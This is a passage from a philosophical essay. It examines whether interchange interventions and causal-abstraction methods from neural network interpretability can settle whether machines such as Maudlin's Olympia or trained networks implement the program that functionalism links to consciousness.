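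The five conditions concern how a system would respond, but whether a part is active is a fact about a particular run. The requirement of active parts therefore has to be a separate condition, and what a system realises can change from one run to the next. For example, if Olympia starts with 5 in the troughs, a copy of Klara takes over at the second trough and is active from then on. An experience could plausibly begin at that point, even though the whole machine satisfied the same table before and after.

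### Inside the XOR gate

The harder problem is that a part can be active as a whole while most of what is inside it does nothing. Suppose the recurrent machine's XOR gate has two channels running from the x register to the y register. The direct channel passes on the value of x, and the reversing channel passes on its opposite. If u is 0, the direct channel opens and the reversing one closes. If u is 1, the reversing channel opens and the direct one closes.

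The machine starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and receives only 0s as input. The two registers swap values at every step, and the reversing channel never carries anything to y. Before the next run, someone hangs a small piece of metal in that channel so that the channel would jam and deliver 0 whenever u was 1. The gate is now wrong in one case out of four, when x is 0 and u is 1. On a second run with the same inputs, both registers hold the same values at each step as before.

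If the relevant parts are the registers, all of them are active throughout, so the counterfactuals about u = 1 count. The metal has changed what the y register would do, so the machine no longer realises the target. Any experience that depended on the target would have to stop, although nothing touched the metal. Maudlin's second block raises the same problem, but this machine was supposed to be a clear case of active parts carrying the counterfactuals.

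If the relevant parts are the channels, the metal is harmless because it sits in an idle part. But then the counterfactuals about u = 1 didn't count before the metal was there either. So on a run of 0s, even the intact machine doesn't realise the XOR rule, and Kanai and Ma's own example of success fails.

We can also choose larger parts. If we count the armature and all the copies of Klara as a single control unit, something in that unit moves at every step. Olympia then has an active part that carries all the right counterfactuals. So whether Olympia meets the theory's requirement depends on where someone draws the boundary, but the theory was supposed to give an answer that doesn't depend on observers.

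Kanai and Ma admit that they have no rule for choosing the grain, the scale at which one divides a system into parts. Integrated information theory does, selecting the scale at which its measure of integration is highest. They argue that leaving the grain open doesn't weaken their main results, which are conditional on a chosen grain. That is true of the preservation theorem, but a conditional result isn't enough for the reply to Olympia, because changing the grain changes which parts are idle. They also say that differences below the chosen grain don't count, because such differences don't change how the system responds to interventions. The metal in the gate is small, but it does change those responses, since the y register would now get the wrong value when u is 1.

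The best reply is to use the target to set the level of detail and then ask which part holds each variable. The target in the example has variables for x, y and u, but none for the channels inside a gate. In the recurrent machine, the same register holds y whatever the input is. In Olympia, the armature's position represents the machine's internal state if the troughs hold 3, but if the troughs hold 5, the gears of a copy of Klara, a different part of the machine, represent it. A defender can reject the combined control unit as an artificial grouping, because removing all the copies would not affect the run, whereas removing the y register would stop the recurrent machine at once.

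This reply separates Olympia from an ordinary computer without looking inside any gates, but it doesn't deal with the metal in the reversing channel, because the y register is the same part with or without the metal. The defender has to either say that the metal abolishes the experience or adopt Klein's idea that a machine can implement a program on some inputs only. Klein's idea seems better, since the defender appealed to active parts to avoid saying that untouched metal could abolish an experience. On that view, the machine runs the program on series of 0s, and the metal affects only runs in which a 1 arrives.

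But this view reduces the program that matters for experience to what the active parts support. On a run of 0s, they support only a rule that swaps the values of x and y, and the input plays no role. Which parts count as active also depends on the length of the run. If a 1 arrives at step 3, the reversing channel has been active during the run, but it seems wrong for an experience at step 1 to depend on that. Counting each step separately avoids this problem, but then more of the machine counts as idle at any given time.

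The shrinking can also continue below the level of channels. In an electronic inverter, one transistor pulls the output up and another pulls it down, and in a steady state only one of them conducts. Removing the transistor that is off wouldn't change the output at that moment. But if we exclude it, we also lose the counterfactual about the opposite value, and very little is left beyond what actually happened. The shrinking stops only when a single part covers both cases, like a float that rests at one height and would have risen if the water had been higher. The float is active, and the same physical mechanism that holds it at its actual height carries the counterfactual.

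The difference between active and idle parts is real, but it depends on how the machine is built. Two computers could have the same registers and run the same program, one with a single mechanism for both values of each variable and the other with a separate mechanism for each value. If we apply the requirement of active parts at every level of detail, only the first computer keeps most of its counterfactuals. A functionalist who thinks both would be conscious has to apply the requirement only down to a coarser level and accept that some idle parts matter below it.

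## What interchange interventions would report about Olympia

Maudlin designed Olympia so that its activity on one tape reveals almost nothing about what it would do on another. In an interchange intervention, the tester changes the run and checks the result. This should distinguish Olympia from the bare armature, but whether it does depends on which tapes the tester uses. Neither Maudlin nor the researchers who developed interchange interventions apply the test to these machines, so the scores below are a worked analysis, not a published result. The analysis uses the program that adds 1 to a binary number and the Olympia built around its run on the input 3.

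### Testing with one tape

If the tester uses only the chosen tape, which holds 3, the base and the source of every interchange are both 3. The tester runs the armature, pauses it after two steps, and sets its position to the one it has after two steps on 3, which is where it already is. The armature then carries on and leaves 4 in the troughs, as the program requires. The same thing happens whichever step the tester pauses at, so the armature scores 100%.

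Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when the base and the source are always the same single input, interchange-intervention accuracy is ordinary accuracy. With one tape, the tester therefore learns only that the machine ends up with the right number. A rock whose successive states were labelled to match the run from 3 would also pass, because replacing a state with itself changes nothing. One tape can test only a trace of the program, and a trace is all that Bishop attributes to open systems.

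Klara and the complete Olympia also score 100%, as do the versions of Olympia with extra metal between the gears or with rusted chains. A simple precaution is to count only the swaps that should change the output. With one tape there are no such swaps, so these machines get no score instead of a perfect one.

### Adding a second tape

Now let the tape hold either 3 or 5. After its first two steps, the program's behavior depends on what is on the tape at that point and on the machine's configuration, which is its internal state and head position. We can treat the configuration as a single variable and swap it.

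After two steps on 3, the machine has emptied the units and twos troughs and is in the carry state over the fours. After two steps on 5, it has emptied the units trough, filled the twos trough and halted there, so the troughs hold 6.

If the base is 3 and the source is 5, the machine halts with all its troughs empty, leaving 0. If the base is 5 and the source is 3, the troughs hold 6, but the machine is in the carry state over a full fours trough. It empties that trough, moves to the eights trough and fills it, which leaves 10.

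| Base tape | Tape that supplies the configuration | Program's result | Armature alone | Olympia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The armature is over the fours trough after two steps on either tape, so swapping its position changes nothing. Olympia leaves 4 every time, which is right in one case out of four.

The alignment map fails before anyone runs a swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues label each internal state with the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. They write that the abstraction doesn't hold when one internal state needs two labels. The armature's position over the fours would need both "carry, over the fours" and "halted, over the twos". The rock labelled as a traffic light had the same problem.

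Olympia gets all four cases right. On tape 5, a copy of Klara takes over at the twos trough, fills it and halts, and the armature stops. If the tester puts the machinery in that final state but keeps the water levels from the run on 3, nothing more happens and the result is 0. In the opposite swap, the tester blocks every copy and sets the armature moving as it arrives at the fours trough, but uses the water levels from the run on 5. The fours trough is therefore full, so its float rises and unblocks a copy in the carry state, which empties the trough and fills the eights trough.

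The eight tapes from 0 to 7 give 64 pairs. Olympia gives the right result on all 64, and the armature does so on 8. Olympia's result is correct because Maudlin designed Olympia to have the program's counterfactuals.

Testing with the same two tapes also detects the extra metal. If the metal hangs in every copy of Klara, Olympia still scores 100% on tape 3 alone, because nothing touches the metal. With tapes 3 and 5, Olympia gets two or three of the four swaps wrong, depending on whether a jammed copy would still stop the armature, which Maudlin doesn't specify. If the chains are rusted, they snap, the armature carries on, and the results are the same as for the armature alone.

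Swaps can also reveal faults that running the tested tapes alone would not. Suppose the metal hangs only in the copy at the fours trough, so that the machine fails only on 7. It answers correctly on tapes 0 to 6, but three of the 49 swaps those tapes allow go wrong, the ones with 3 as the source and 4, 5 or 6 as the base. Each brings the moving armature to a full fours trough, which otherwise happens only on tape 7. The machine scores 46 out of 49, or about 94%, because of a fault in a part that stays idle on every tested tape.

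### Separating the state from the head's location

These swaps changed the machine's internal state and head position together. The two are separate in the machine table, so we can also ask what would happen if only the state changed.

If we use 5 as the base again and copy only the internal state from the run on 3, the program returns to the carry state, but its head is still over the twos trough, which it has just filled. It empties the twos trough, then the fours, and fills the eights, leaving 8.

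The tester can't make this swap on Olympia in the obvious way. On tape 3, Olympia is in the carry state because its armature is over the fours trough, so copying the armature's position copies the location too, and Olympia gives 10 instead of 8. Klara uses its gears for the state and its head for the location, so the tester can change one without the other, and Klara gives 8. A test that tries to change only the state therefore distinguishes two machines that give the same answer on every tape.

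Olympia is less clearly at fault. Maudlin forbids defining the machine's state in terms of the tape's, but he doesn't forbid defining it in terms of the head's location. That second restriction comes from the alignment map, which, like Chalmers's definition, needs a separate part for each variable.

One option is to merge the two variables, as in the table above, so that Olympia passes as an implementation of a slightly coarser algorithm. The other is to describe Olympia with different variables, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call "recarving". They illustrate this with a different circuit for the same-different task. One of its middle variables, D1, records whether the first pair matches, and the other, D2, holds the final answer. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but comparing D1 with D2 shows whether it does. Setting the first relation to "same" without disturbing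 the second requires fixing D1 at 1 and giving D2 a new rule, so that it compares only the two objects in the second pair.

Recarving Olympia takes a similar operation. On tape 5, the copy of Klara at the twos trough has taken over, so the tester has to turn that copy's gears back to the carry state and let it run. This gives 8, the correct result. But different parts of Olympia hold the same variable on different tapes, so the tester has had to translate the position of an armature into the position of some gears. Someone who thinks every counterfactual of the program counts can accept this translation, but someone who requires active parts to support the counterfactuals has a good reason to deny that Olympia runs the program on tape 3.

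### A network with every weight set to zero

The same-different network shows that this depends little on clockwork. On the four inputs in which both pairs match (0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111), both differences are zero, so every hidden unit and the output are 0. Setting all the network's weights to zero leaves every unit's value unchanged on these four inputs.

The four inputs give 16 swaps for each middle variable. The circuit always requires an output of 0, meaning that the two relations match, and the network with zero weights always outputs 0, so it scores 100%. Over all sixteen binary inputs, 0 is the right output for only 128 of the 256 swaps, so the network's score falls to 50%. Even 50% overstates how well the network matches the circuit, because its output never changes in the 128 swaps where it should.

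The comparison with Olympia is closest for the input 0000, where no connection in either network carries a signal. On 1100, two signals reach unit H1 in the intact network and cancel each other, while none reach it in the other network. Someone who thinks only actual activity matters could count that as a difference, even though the units end up with the same values. On 0000, the intact network's weights are as inactive as Olympia's copies of Klara, and a tester who uses only that input can't find out whether the weights are there.

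### A difference 199 times as large

The intact network passes on every binary input, but it also accepts other numbers, and on some of those it fails. Recall that p is the difference within the first pair, q is the difference within the second, and the output is

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

When both pairs differ, the relations match, so the output should be zero. Suppose p is larger than q. The expression inside the ReLU is then

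p − q − 0.99p − 0.99q = 0.01p − 1.99q,

which is positive whenever p is more than 199 times q. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), p is 1 and q is 0.001, and the output is 0.01 − 0.00199 = 0.00801. The circuit requires zero. The network has treated a small difference as if it were no difference.

Changing the weight changes when the network fails but doesn't prevent failure. If we write the weight as 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, the network fails once one difference is more than (2 − ε)/ε times the other. With ε at 0.001, that ratio is 1,999. But when only one pair differs, the output is ε times the difference, so a smaller ε also shrinks the correct signal. With ε at zero, the output is always zero and the network can't detect a mismatch.

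The larger network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues check by computer has a similar output formula. It represents each of three shapes by a pair of numbers. Measured by the sum of the differences between those numbers, the shapes are 1.304, 1.581 and 1.617 apart, so the largest distance is only about 1.24 times the smallest. With ε at 0.01, none of the 531,441 double swaps would come close to the ratio at which the network fails. A fourth shape that the network represented almost exactly like one of the others could make it fail at once.

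An average score can hide such a failure even when the tester includes the input that causes it. If we add (1, 0, 0.001, 0) to the sixteen binary inputs, each variable has 289 swaps, of which 9 fail, so the score is still about 97%. Among a million ordinary inputs, one input like this would make no visible difference to the score.

### States that no input produces

The input (1, 0, 0.001, 0) is unusual, but a tester can run the network on it. However, no input can produce an internal state in which H1 and H2 are both 1, because H1 is positive only if x1 is greater than x2, and H2 is positive only if x2 is greater than x1.

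An experimenter could still force H1 and H2 to be 1. If H3 and H4 stay at 0, p becomes 2, q stays at 0, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means that the relations differ. But in the alignment map that Geiger, Harding and Icard give for this network, B1 is 1 whenever H1 and H2 are equal. Read literally, the map treats the forced state as "same", for which the circuit requires an output of 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the contradiction by limiting this kind of abstraction to values that occur when the network runs on its inputs.

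The limit is justified because the labels for internal states come from running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. A state that never occurs gets no label, so there is no algorithm output to compare with the network's. An interchange intervention always allows this comparison, because the value it inserts comes from a real run on some source input.

The inserted value must be one that some input produces, but the resulting overall state need not be. When the tester moves Olympia's configuration from tape 3 to tape 5, the armature arrives at the fours trough while the twos trough is full. Each part's state occurs naturally, but no tape produces the combination, because the armature reaches the fours only after emptying the twos. Recursive interchange interventions go further by taking values from a run that an earlier swap has already altered. In a trained network, an unnatural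 combination may drive the output along a pathway that ordinary runs never use.

Testing more inputs can therefore narrow the gap between tested and untested inputs, but it can't reach states that no input produces. It could reach Maudlin's idle machinery, since for each copy of Klara some tape would start it. It couldn't reach the flashing state of Chalmers's traffic light, which never occurs. The light's table has a row for flashing, but if no run includes flashing, an interchange intervention has nothing to copy that state from.

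These two kinds of unreached state have different consequences for whether a system implements a program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* requires every state of the automaton to have a physical counterpart, but doesn't require every physical state to have a label. The forced state of H1 and H2 needn't count against the same-different network, because we can leave it unlabelled. The flashing state is in the table, so it must have a physical counterpart.

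### Passing with stored recordings

A device can also pass by storing answers. It needs n recordings to give the right outputs on n inputs, and it may need n² to pass the swaps for one variable, because every base can be paired with every source.

Such a device could work by numbering the tested inputs and, on each run, writing the current input's number in a part that stands for the variable. It then looks up an output in a table with a row for every input and a column for every number. On an ordinary run, the row and column belong to the same input. When a tester replaces the number with the one from a source run, the device reads a different column and returns the answer stored for that base and source. It therefore passes every swap without comparing any shapes.

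With sixteen inputs, the table has 256 entries. If two variables can come from two different sources, it needs 4,096 (16³). Testing a language model on 10,000 prompts would take 100 million entries for one variable and a trillion for two. The size of the table makes a recording a less plausible explanation of success, but doesn't rule it out. Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial gets its counterfactuals in a similar way.

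The number of entries also depends on how many values the variable has. B1 has two, so a device that stored B1's value instead of the input's number would need 16 × 2 = 32 entries. A table that took only B1 and B2 as inputs would need four entries, but it would be the last gate of the circuit. There is no sharp line between storing answers and implementing the algorithm in small steps that each work like a table. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* likewise doesn't rule out every table.

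Stored answers are easier to expose with inputs that weren't available when the device was built. The device with numbered inputs has no number for a new one, whereas Klara can add 1 to a number nobody has tried before. Running more swaps among the old inputs doesn't provide this check, because n² swaps still come from only n inputs.

### What the test reaches on each view

If every counterfactual of the program counts, interchange interventions test a sample of the relevant counterfactuals. The sample covers the parts of the machine table that the tested inputs use, along with some combinations that only swaps produce. A perfect score does not establish what happens on untested inputs or in states that no input reaches. On this view, the extra metal in Olympia is a real defect, and a tester who chooses the right tapes can find it.

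If only actual activity counts, accuracy measures the wrong thing, because the only fact about the actual run that enters the score is its output. Olympia has the same activity on tape 3 with and without the metal, but the scores differ once the tester adds tape 5. Klara and Olympia have very different activity on tape 3 but the same score on all eight tapes, at least when the tester swaps the whole configuration.

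If active parts have to support the counterfactuals, the test is incomplete, because it checks the counterfactuals but not whether the parts are active. Olympia passes all 64 swaps of its configuration, yet on this view it isn't running the program on tape 3. A tester could get some of the missing information from the alignment map by listing the parts that a variable needs and checking which of them did anything on the base run. For Olympia's configuration, the list has to include the copies of Klara, none of which moves on tape 3.

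Klein allows a machine to implement a program on some inputs and not on others, but testing whether it does so on one input still requires more than that input. On tape 3 alone, the armature gets the same perfect score as Klara. To find out whether a machine left 4 in the troughs because they had held 3, the tester has to change what they hold.

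## Whether flexible mappings make the test too easy to pass

A device that numbers its inputs can pass every interchange intervention by storing an answer for each pair of base and source. If the alignment map holds that table instead, the network needs no special construction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task if researchers may use any one-to-one map and insert only values that some input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard report this proof as a reason to doubt that their condition is sufficient for implementation.

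### How the proof works

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- Different inputs put each layer in different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every output and every layer, some state of that layer would make the network give that output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate in a suitable layer, in the right order, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
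- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable and the inputs are numbered. For a single layer, the map sends the state produced by input 3 to the code (3, 3), the state produced by input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the variable, and the second is spare. A tester runs the network on input 3 but replaces the variable's value with the one from input 7, which makes the code (7, 3).

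No ordinary run has the code (7, 3), because the two numbers are always equal on ordinary runs. Whoever builds the map can therefore pair (7, 3) with any unused state of the layer. They work out what the algorithm would output if its variable came from input 7 and everything else from input 3, then pick a state that makes the network give that output.

The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. States very close to it lead to the same output, so there are more candidates than even an infinite list could contain. The codes that need a state fit in such a list, so the builder never runs out of states. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, and at each layer they also give codes to the states that swaps in earlier layers produce.

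In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm. The network only needs a different state for each input and some state that leads to each output.

The map can't correct the network's ordinary mistakes, though. If base and source are both input 3, the code stays (3, 3), and translating it back gives the original state and the network's own answer. This is why the theorem needs a network that already performs the task. But failing to meet this requirement barely lowers interchange-intervention accuracy. With 16 inputs, a network that met the other four assumptions but got every ordinary answer wrong could still pass 240 of the 256 swaps, or about 94%.

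Some systems fall outside the theorem because they lose information. In the hand-built same-different network, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set the first hidden layer to zero. Suppose the algorithm stores the first object, and the base input is (0, 1, 0, 0). Swapping in the first object from (0, 0, 0, 0) should leave the output at "the relations differ", while swapping it in from (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the output to "the relations match". Both sources supply the same hidden state, so no map can get both swaps right. Olympia's bare armature also falls outside the theorem, because it keeps no record of what the troughs held.

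Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps all inputs distinct in every layer with probability 1 if it has random starting weights and its numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round their numbers and so have finitely many states, which means the proof describes an idealised network. We need experiments to show how much of the problem remains in a real one.

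### Networks that pass without being able to do the task

The first experiments again use the same-different task with random vectors, and a network with three hidden layers that answers more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. Sutter and colleagues tried maps that pick out whole units, linear maps (rotations, as in distributed alignment search) and non-linear maps. Each non-linear map was a neural network that can be run backwards, because the method has to translate states back.

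With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then stops storing them separately, but the results with non-linear maps don't support that conclusion.

They then tested untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

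A second set of experiments uses language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task is indirect object identification. For example, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

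Only the two larger models learned this task, but with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size scored 100%. The small models did worse after training than before, possibly because training had confined their internal states to fewer directions and made the inputs harder to tell apart. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five differently initialised versions of the largest model, they failed to find an alignment for one of them, and they suspect this was because they hadn't trained the map well enough.

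The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly following the model's performance. The map could therefore be simpler as training progressed, which suggests that the model was gradually taking over computation that the map had been doing.

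Anyone who checks the ordinary answers of an untrained model that scores 100% will reject it, and the formal definition of abstraction requires those answers to be right. A more worrying result concerns networks that do perform their task, which is to look at three pairs of objects and answer yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms give the correct answer. One checks "first and second" and "second and third", then combines the results with "or". The other checks the second pair by itself, checks "first or third", and combines the results with "and".

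Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, so the correct answer was known. They did this by running swaps during training and adjusting the weights until the swaps gave the right results. Rotations gave the correct algorithm a perfect score in the layer they had trained, and gave the wrong one about 0.75 in one case and 0.65 in the other. Non-linear maps almost erased the difference in the first case and gave both algorithms perfect scores in the second. All the networks answered over 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly, so checking their behaviour wouldn't have shown which algorithm they used.

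### What success on new inputs shows

The non-linear maps were scored on held-out inputs. For the same-different task, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. The objects are random vectors, so memorising the training inputs would not have helped in the test. The most likely explanation for the untrained networks' scores is that the map had learned to compare vectors. If so, the map's success on new inputs was genuine but came from its own ability rather than the network's.

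The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned. The algorithm that stores the first object never scored much above 50% on the test, even with non-linear maps. With only 1,000 training swaps, a map could memorise them and score over 99% on those same swaps. With the full 1.28 million, it couldn't pass 55% even on the training set.

The network's states help explain the failure. In a check of 1.28 million inputs, no two produced the same state, so the states still contained the information about the first object. But by the third layer, the closest pair of states that agreed on both equalities was only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair that disagreed on at least one. A map that relies on the first object therefore has to separate states that the network has made nearly identical.

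For the language models, the new test sentences reused names that had already appeared. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. The trained model still scored 100% with non-linear maps and fairly high with rotations. This harder test showed that the untrained model's perfect score had depended on particular names.

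This is encouraging, but it only separates a trained model from an untrained one, and asking each model to complete the sentences would do that too. In the experiment with three pairs, the rival algorithm passed on held-out inputs in networks that performed the task. Nobody has shown that a change comparable to the new names would make the rival algorithm fail.

### Counterfactuals supplied by the map

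Functionalists require a system to satisfy the right counterfactuals, so that a rock doesn't count as computing just because someone has labelled its states. But Sutter and colleagues' construction does satisfy them. For example, if the layer had been in the state with the code (7, 3), the network would have given the output the algorithm requires. This counterfactual is true only because someone paired that code with a state that leads to that output.

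Olympia contains the idle machinery that makes its counterfactuals true, but here the counterfactuals depend heavily on a translation that isn't part of the network. On an ordinary run, translating a state and then translating it back changes nothing, so the network would run exactly as before without the translation.

The theorem closely resembles Chalmers's result about systems with a record and a dial, with layers that represent every input differently serving as the record. It doesn't defeat Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions, because the coordinates in the proof aren't separate regions and each can depend on every unit in the layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore overstate the theorem's reach when they think it plausibly defeats all the causal accounts that philosophers had offered before. But Chalmers's requirement also excludes many trained networks, which spread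 their variables over shared units. A functionalist who wants to include those networks has to allow some recoding and say how much.

Without a limit on how flexible the mappings can be, functionalism again comes close to behaviourism. The theorem covers only algorithms for the task that a network performs, so it doesn't imply that every network is conscious. But a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements all of those algorithms, so which algorithm it implements can't explain why it feels a toothache rather than a tickle.

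### The case for linear maps

The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps. Each unit in a network begins by taking a weighted sum of the units before it, so it can read a variable directly if the variable is itself a weighted sum of those units. Information in any other form takes further calculation to extract, and a more flexible map could do that calculation even if the network never does. Rotations, which are linear, also gave more sensible results in the experiments. They favoured the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues had trained into the network, and their results improved as the language model learned its task.

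Sutter and colleagues find this attractive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to think the variables they are looking for are stored linearly.

Some variables aren't stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector stores which symbol it is, and its length stores the position in the sequence. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along one line, and no rotation can put them on separate coordinates. A rule that allowed only rotations would wrongly imply that these networks don't store the two copies as separate variables. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard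 knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, so the rule may do little harm there. But the lack of known cases in the models people have examined doesn't make linearity a requirement for implementation.

Linear maps can also pass when they shouldn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that handles English grammar correctly. The unit records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and nothing else in the model uses it. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swaps along the combined direction then make it look as if the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women, although the model has no such rule.

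### Control and generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem may be partly good news. They compare it to results showing that any agent that behaves successfully in a certain way must contain a certain kind of internal structure. The proof shows how to control a network in terms of ideas such as "same shape", and how to change one variable while leaving the others alone. They want this kind of control from a causal explanation.

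The recipe gives less control than this suggests. Before setting the variable, the controller has to work out what the algorithm would output and then find a state that produces it. Someone who can do that could choose the output directly and ignore the variable. With a good causal explanation, one can change a cause and let the system produce the effect.

Geiger, Harding and Icard worry that the interventions might be too complicated to find or carry out, and they cite the difficulty Sutter and colleagues had in finding them. But most of that difficulty was with the algorithm that stores the first object. For several other algorithms, an ordinary training procedure found maps that worked very well.

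Their second response is better. People usually want an explanation to cover more than the examples they have tested. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and we think the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to use the same comparison on arrows that already works on faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable we called "same" covered only a limited range of things.

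This works in a network only if the network itself brings new inputs to the same variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that to happen when the variable is "native" to how the system works, and think it unlikely when the variable is foreign. The codes in the proof are foreign in this sense, because we can't predict the code for one input from the code for another. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this could justify preferring linear maps, and some experiments on predicting behaviour outside the tested inputs support their suggestion.

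### Explanatory interests and consciousness

These constraints come from what people want from explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that good explanations suit the goals, interests and limitations of their users. They find it hard to see what more than a flexible map someone could ask for when explaining only one precisely defined behaviour. But someone who wants to predict what the network will do with arrows should reject the same map.

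Both people can be right about which explanation serves them. But if having a toothache consists in implementing a certain algorithm, they can't both be right about whether the network implements it, because whether Sam has a toothache doesn't depend on what anyone wants to predict.

Requiring the map to work on all inputs, tested or not, doesn't help either, because the map in the theorem already does. The problem is that nobody could learn that map from a sample. But how much someone can learn from a sample depends on their data and methods, and whether something has a toothache shouldn't depend on those either.

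A functionalist can answer that usefulness is evidence of something that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A street map helps visitors because the streets are there. Similarly, a simple alignment map may predict a network's behaviour because later layers respond to the variable it picks out, and the network's weights determine whether they do. "Native" would then describe the network rather than the researcher. This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it needs a definition of "native", which Geiger, Harding and Icard don't provide. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses a related problem.

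The paper's theory determines which recodings would preserve an abstraction that researchers already have, but not which abstraction to start from.

Any definition must account for degrees of complexity. A network might implement the toothache program under a map with two layers but not under a rotation. Whether it has a toothache would then depend on whether the definition allows two-layer maps. A cutoff between two and three layers looks as arbitrary as one between 40 and 41 faulty rows of a machine table.

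Whether a map is simple also depends on which variables it starts from. A rotation is linear in the activations, the numbers the units hold. A chip stores those numbers as binary digits, which don't change in proportion to the numbers. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) changes all three digits, while going from 4 to 5 (101) changes only one. A map that is linear in the activations is therefore non-linear in the chip's voltages. Someone who thinks the physical chip is conscious has to explain why we should start from the activations, perhaps by pointing out that the chip's arithmetic circuits handle the digits as numbers.

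Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that the right restrictions may differ a lot between brains and artificial networks. That is no problem if the aim is to predict each well. But a functionalist who says that a network is conscious because it runs the same program as a brain needs a single standard for both. Otherwise, the two could count as running the same program only because the standard had changed.

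## Interventions that succeed through pathways normal runs never use

Even when the alignment map is only a rotation, a swap may create a state that no input produces. The swap can then give the right answer through connections that play no part in ordinary runs.

### How a swap leaves the natural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc to show how easily this happens. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the states it reaches on one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The source input puts the layer at (r, 0), and the base input puts it at (0, r). If a tester replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, the layer ends up at (r, r). Each of these values occurs naturally, but the combination never does, because it lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther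 out than the edge of the disc.

Rotating the axes wouldn't help, because a disc looks the same from every angle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. The hand-built same-different network avoids the problem because every combination of its two clusters occurs. In ordinary text, many features occur together, so a language model may never reach some combinations that a tester can create.

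Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move internal states from natural ones in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first method adds the average difference between the states produced by two kinds of input. The second replaces the state with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that tries to rebuild the state from a small number of features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the points in one cloud to turn it into another. With all three methods, the altered states were farther from a sample of natural states than a second natural sample was. They point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some departures don't affect anything a researcher cares about.

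### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states *harmless* if it doesn't affect the claim that the researcher wants to test. The simplest case is a change v that doesn't change the network's output, so that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every relevant state x, where ψ is everything the network does from a given layer onwards. A departure is *pernicious* if it undermines the claim, typically by activating a hidden pathway, which is a route that is inactive on natural internal states but can drive the output under an intervention.

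*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that shows both kinds. The network copies a number x from input to output. It sets three hidden units to h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2 × h2 + h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is zero on every input, so x reaches the output only through h3.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
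| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base 1, with h3 from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base 1, with h1 + h2 from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The intervention in the last row swaps a rotated coordinate, the sum of h1 and h2. It raises the sum from 1 to 5 and keeps the difference between the two units at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2.

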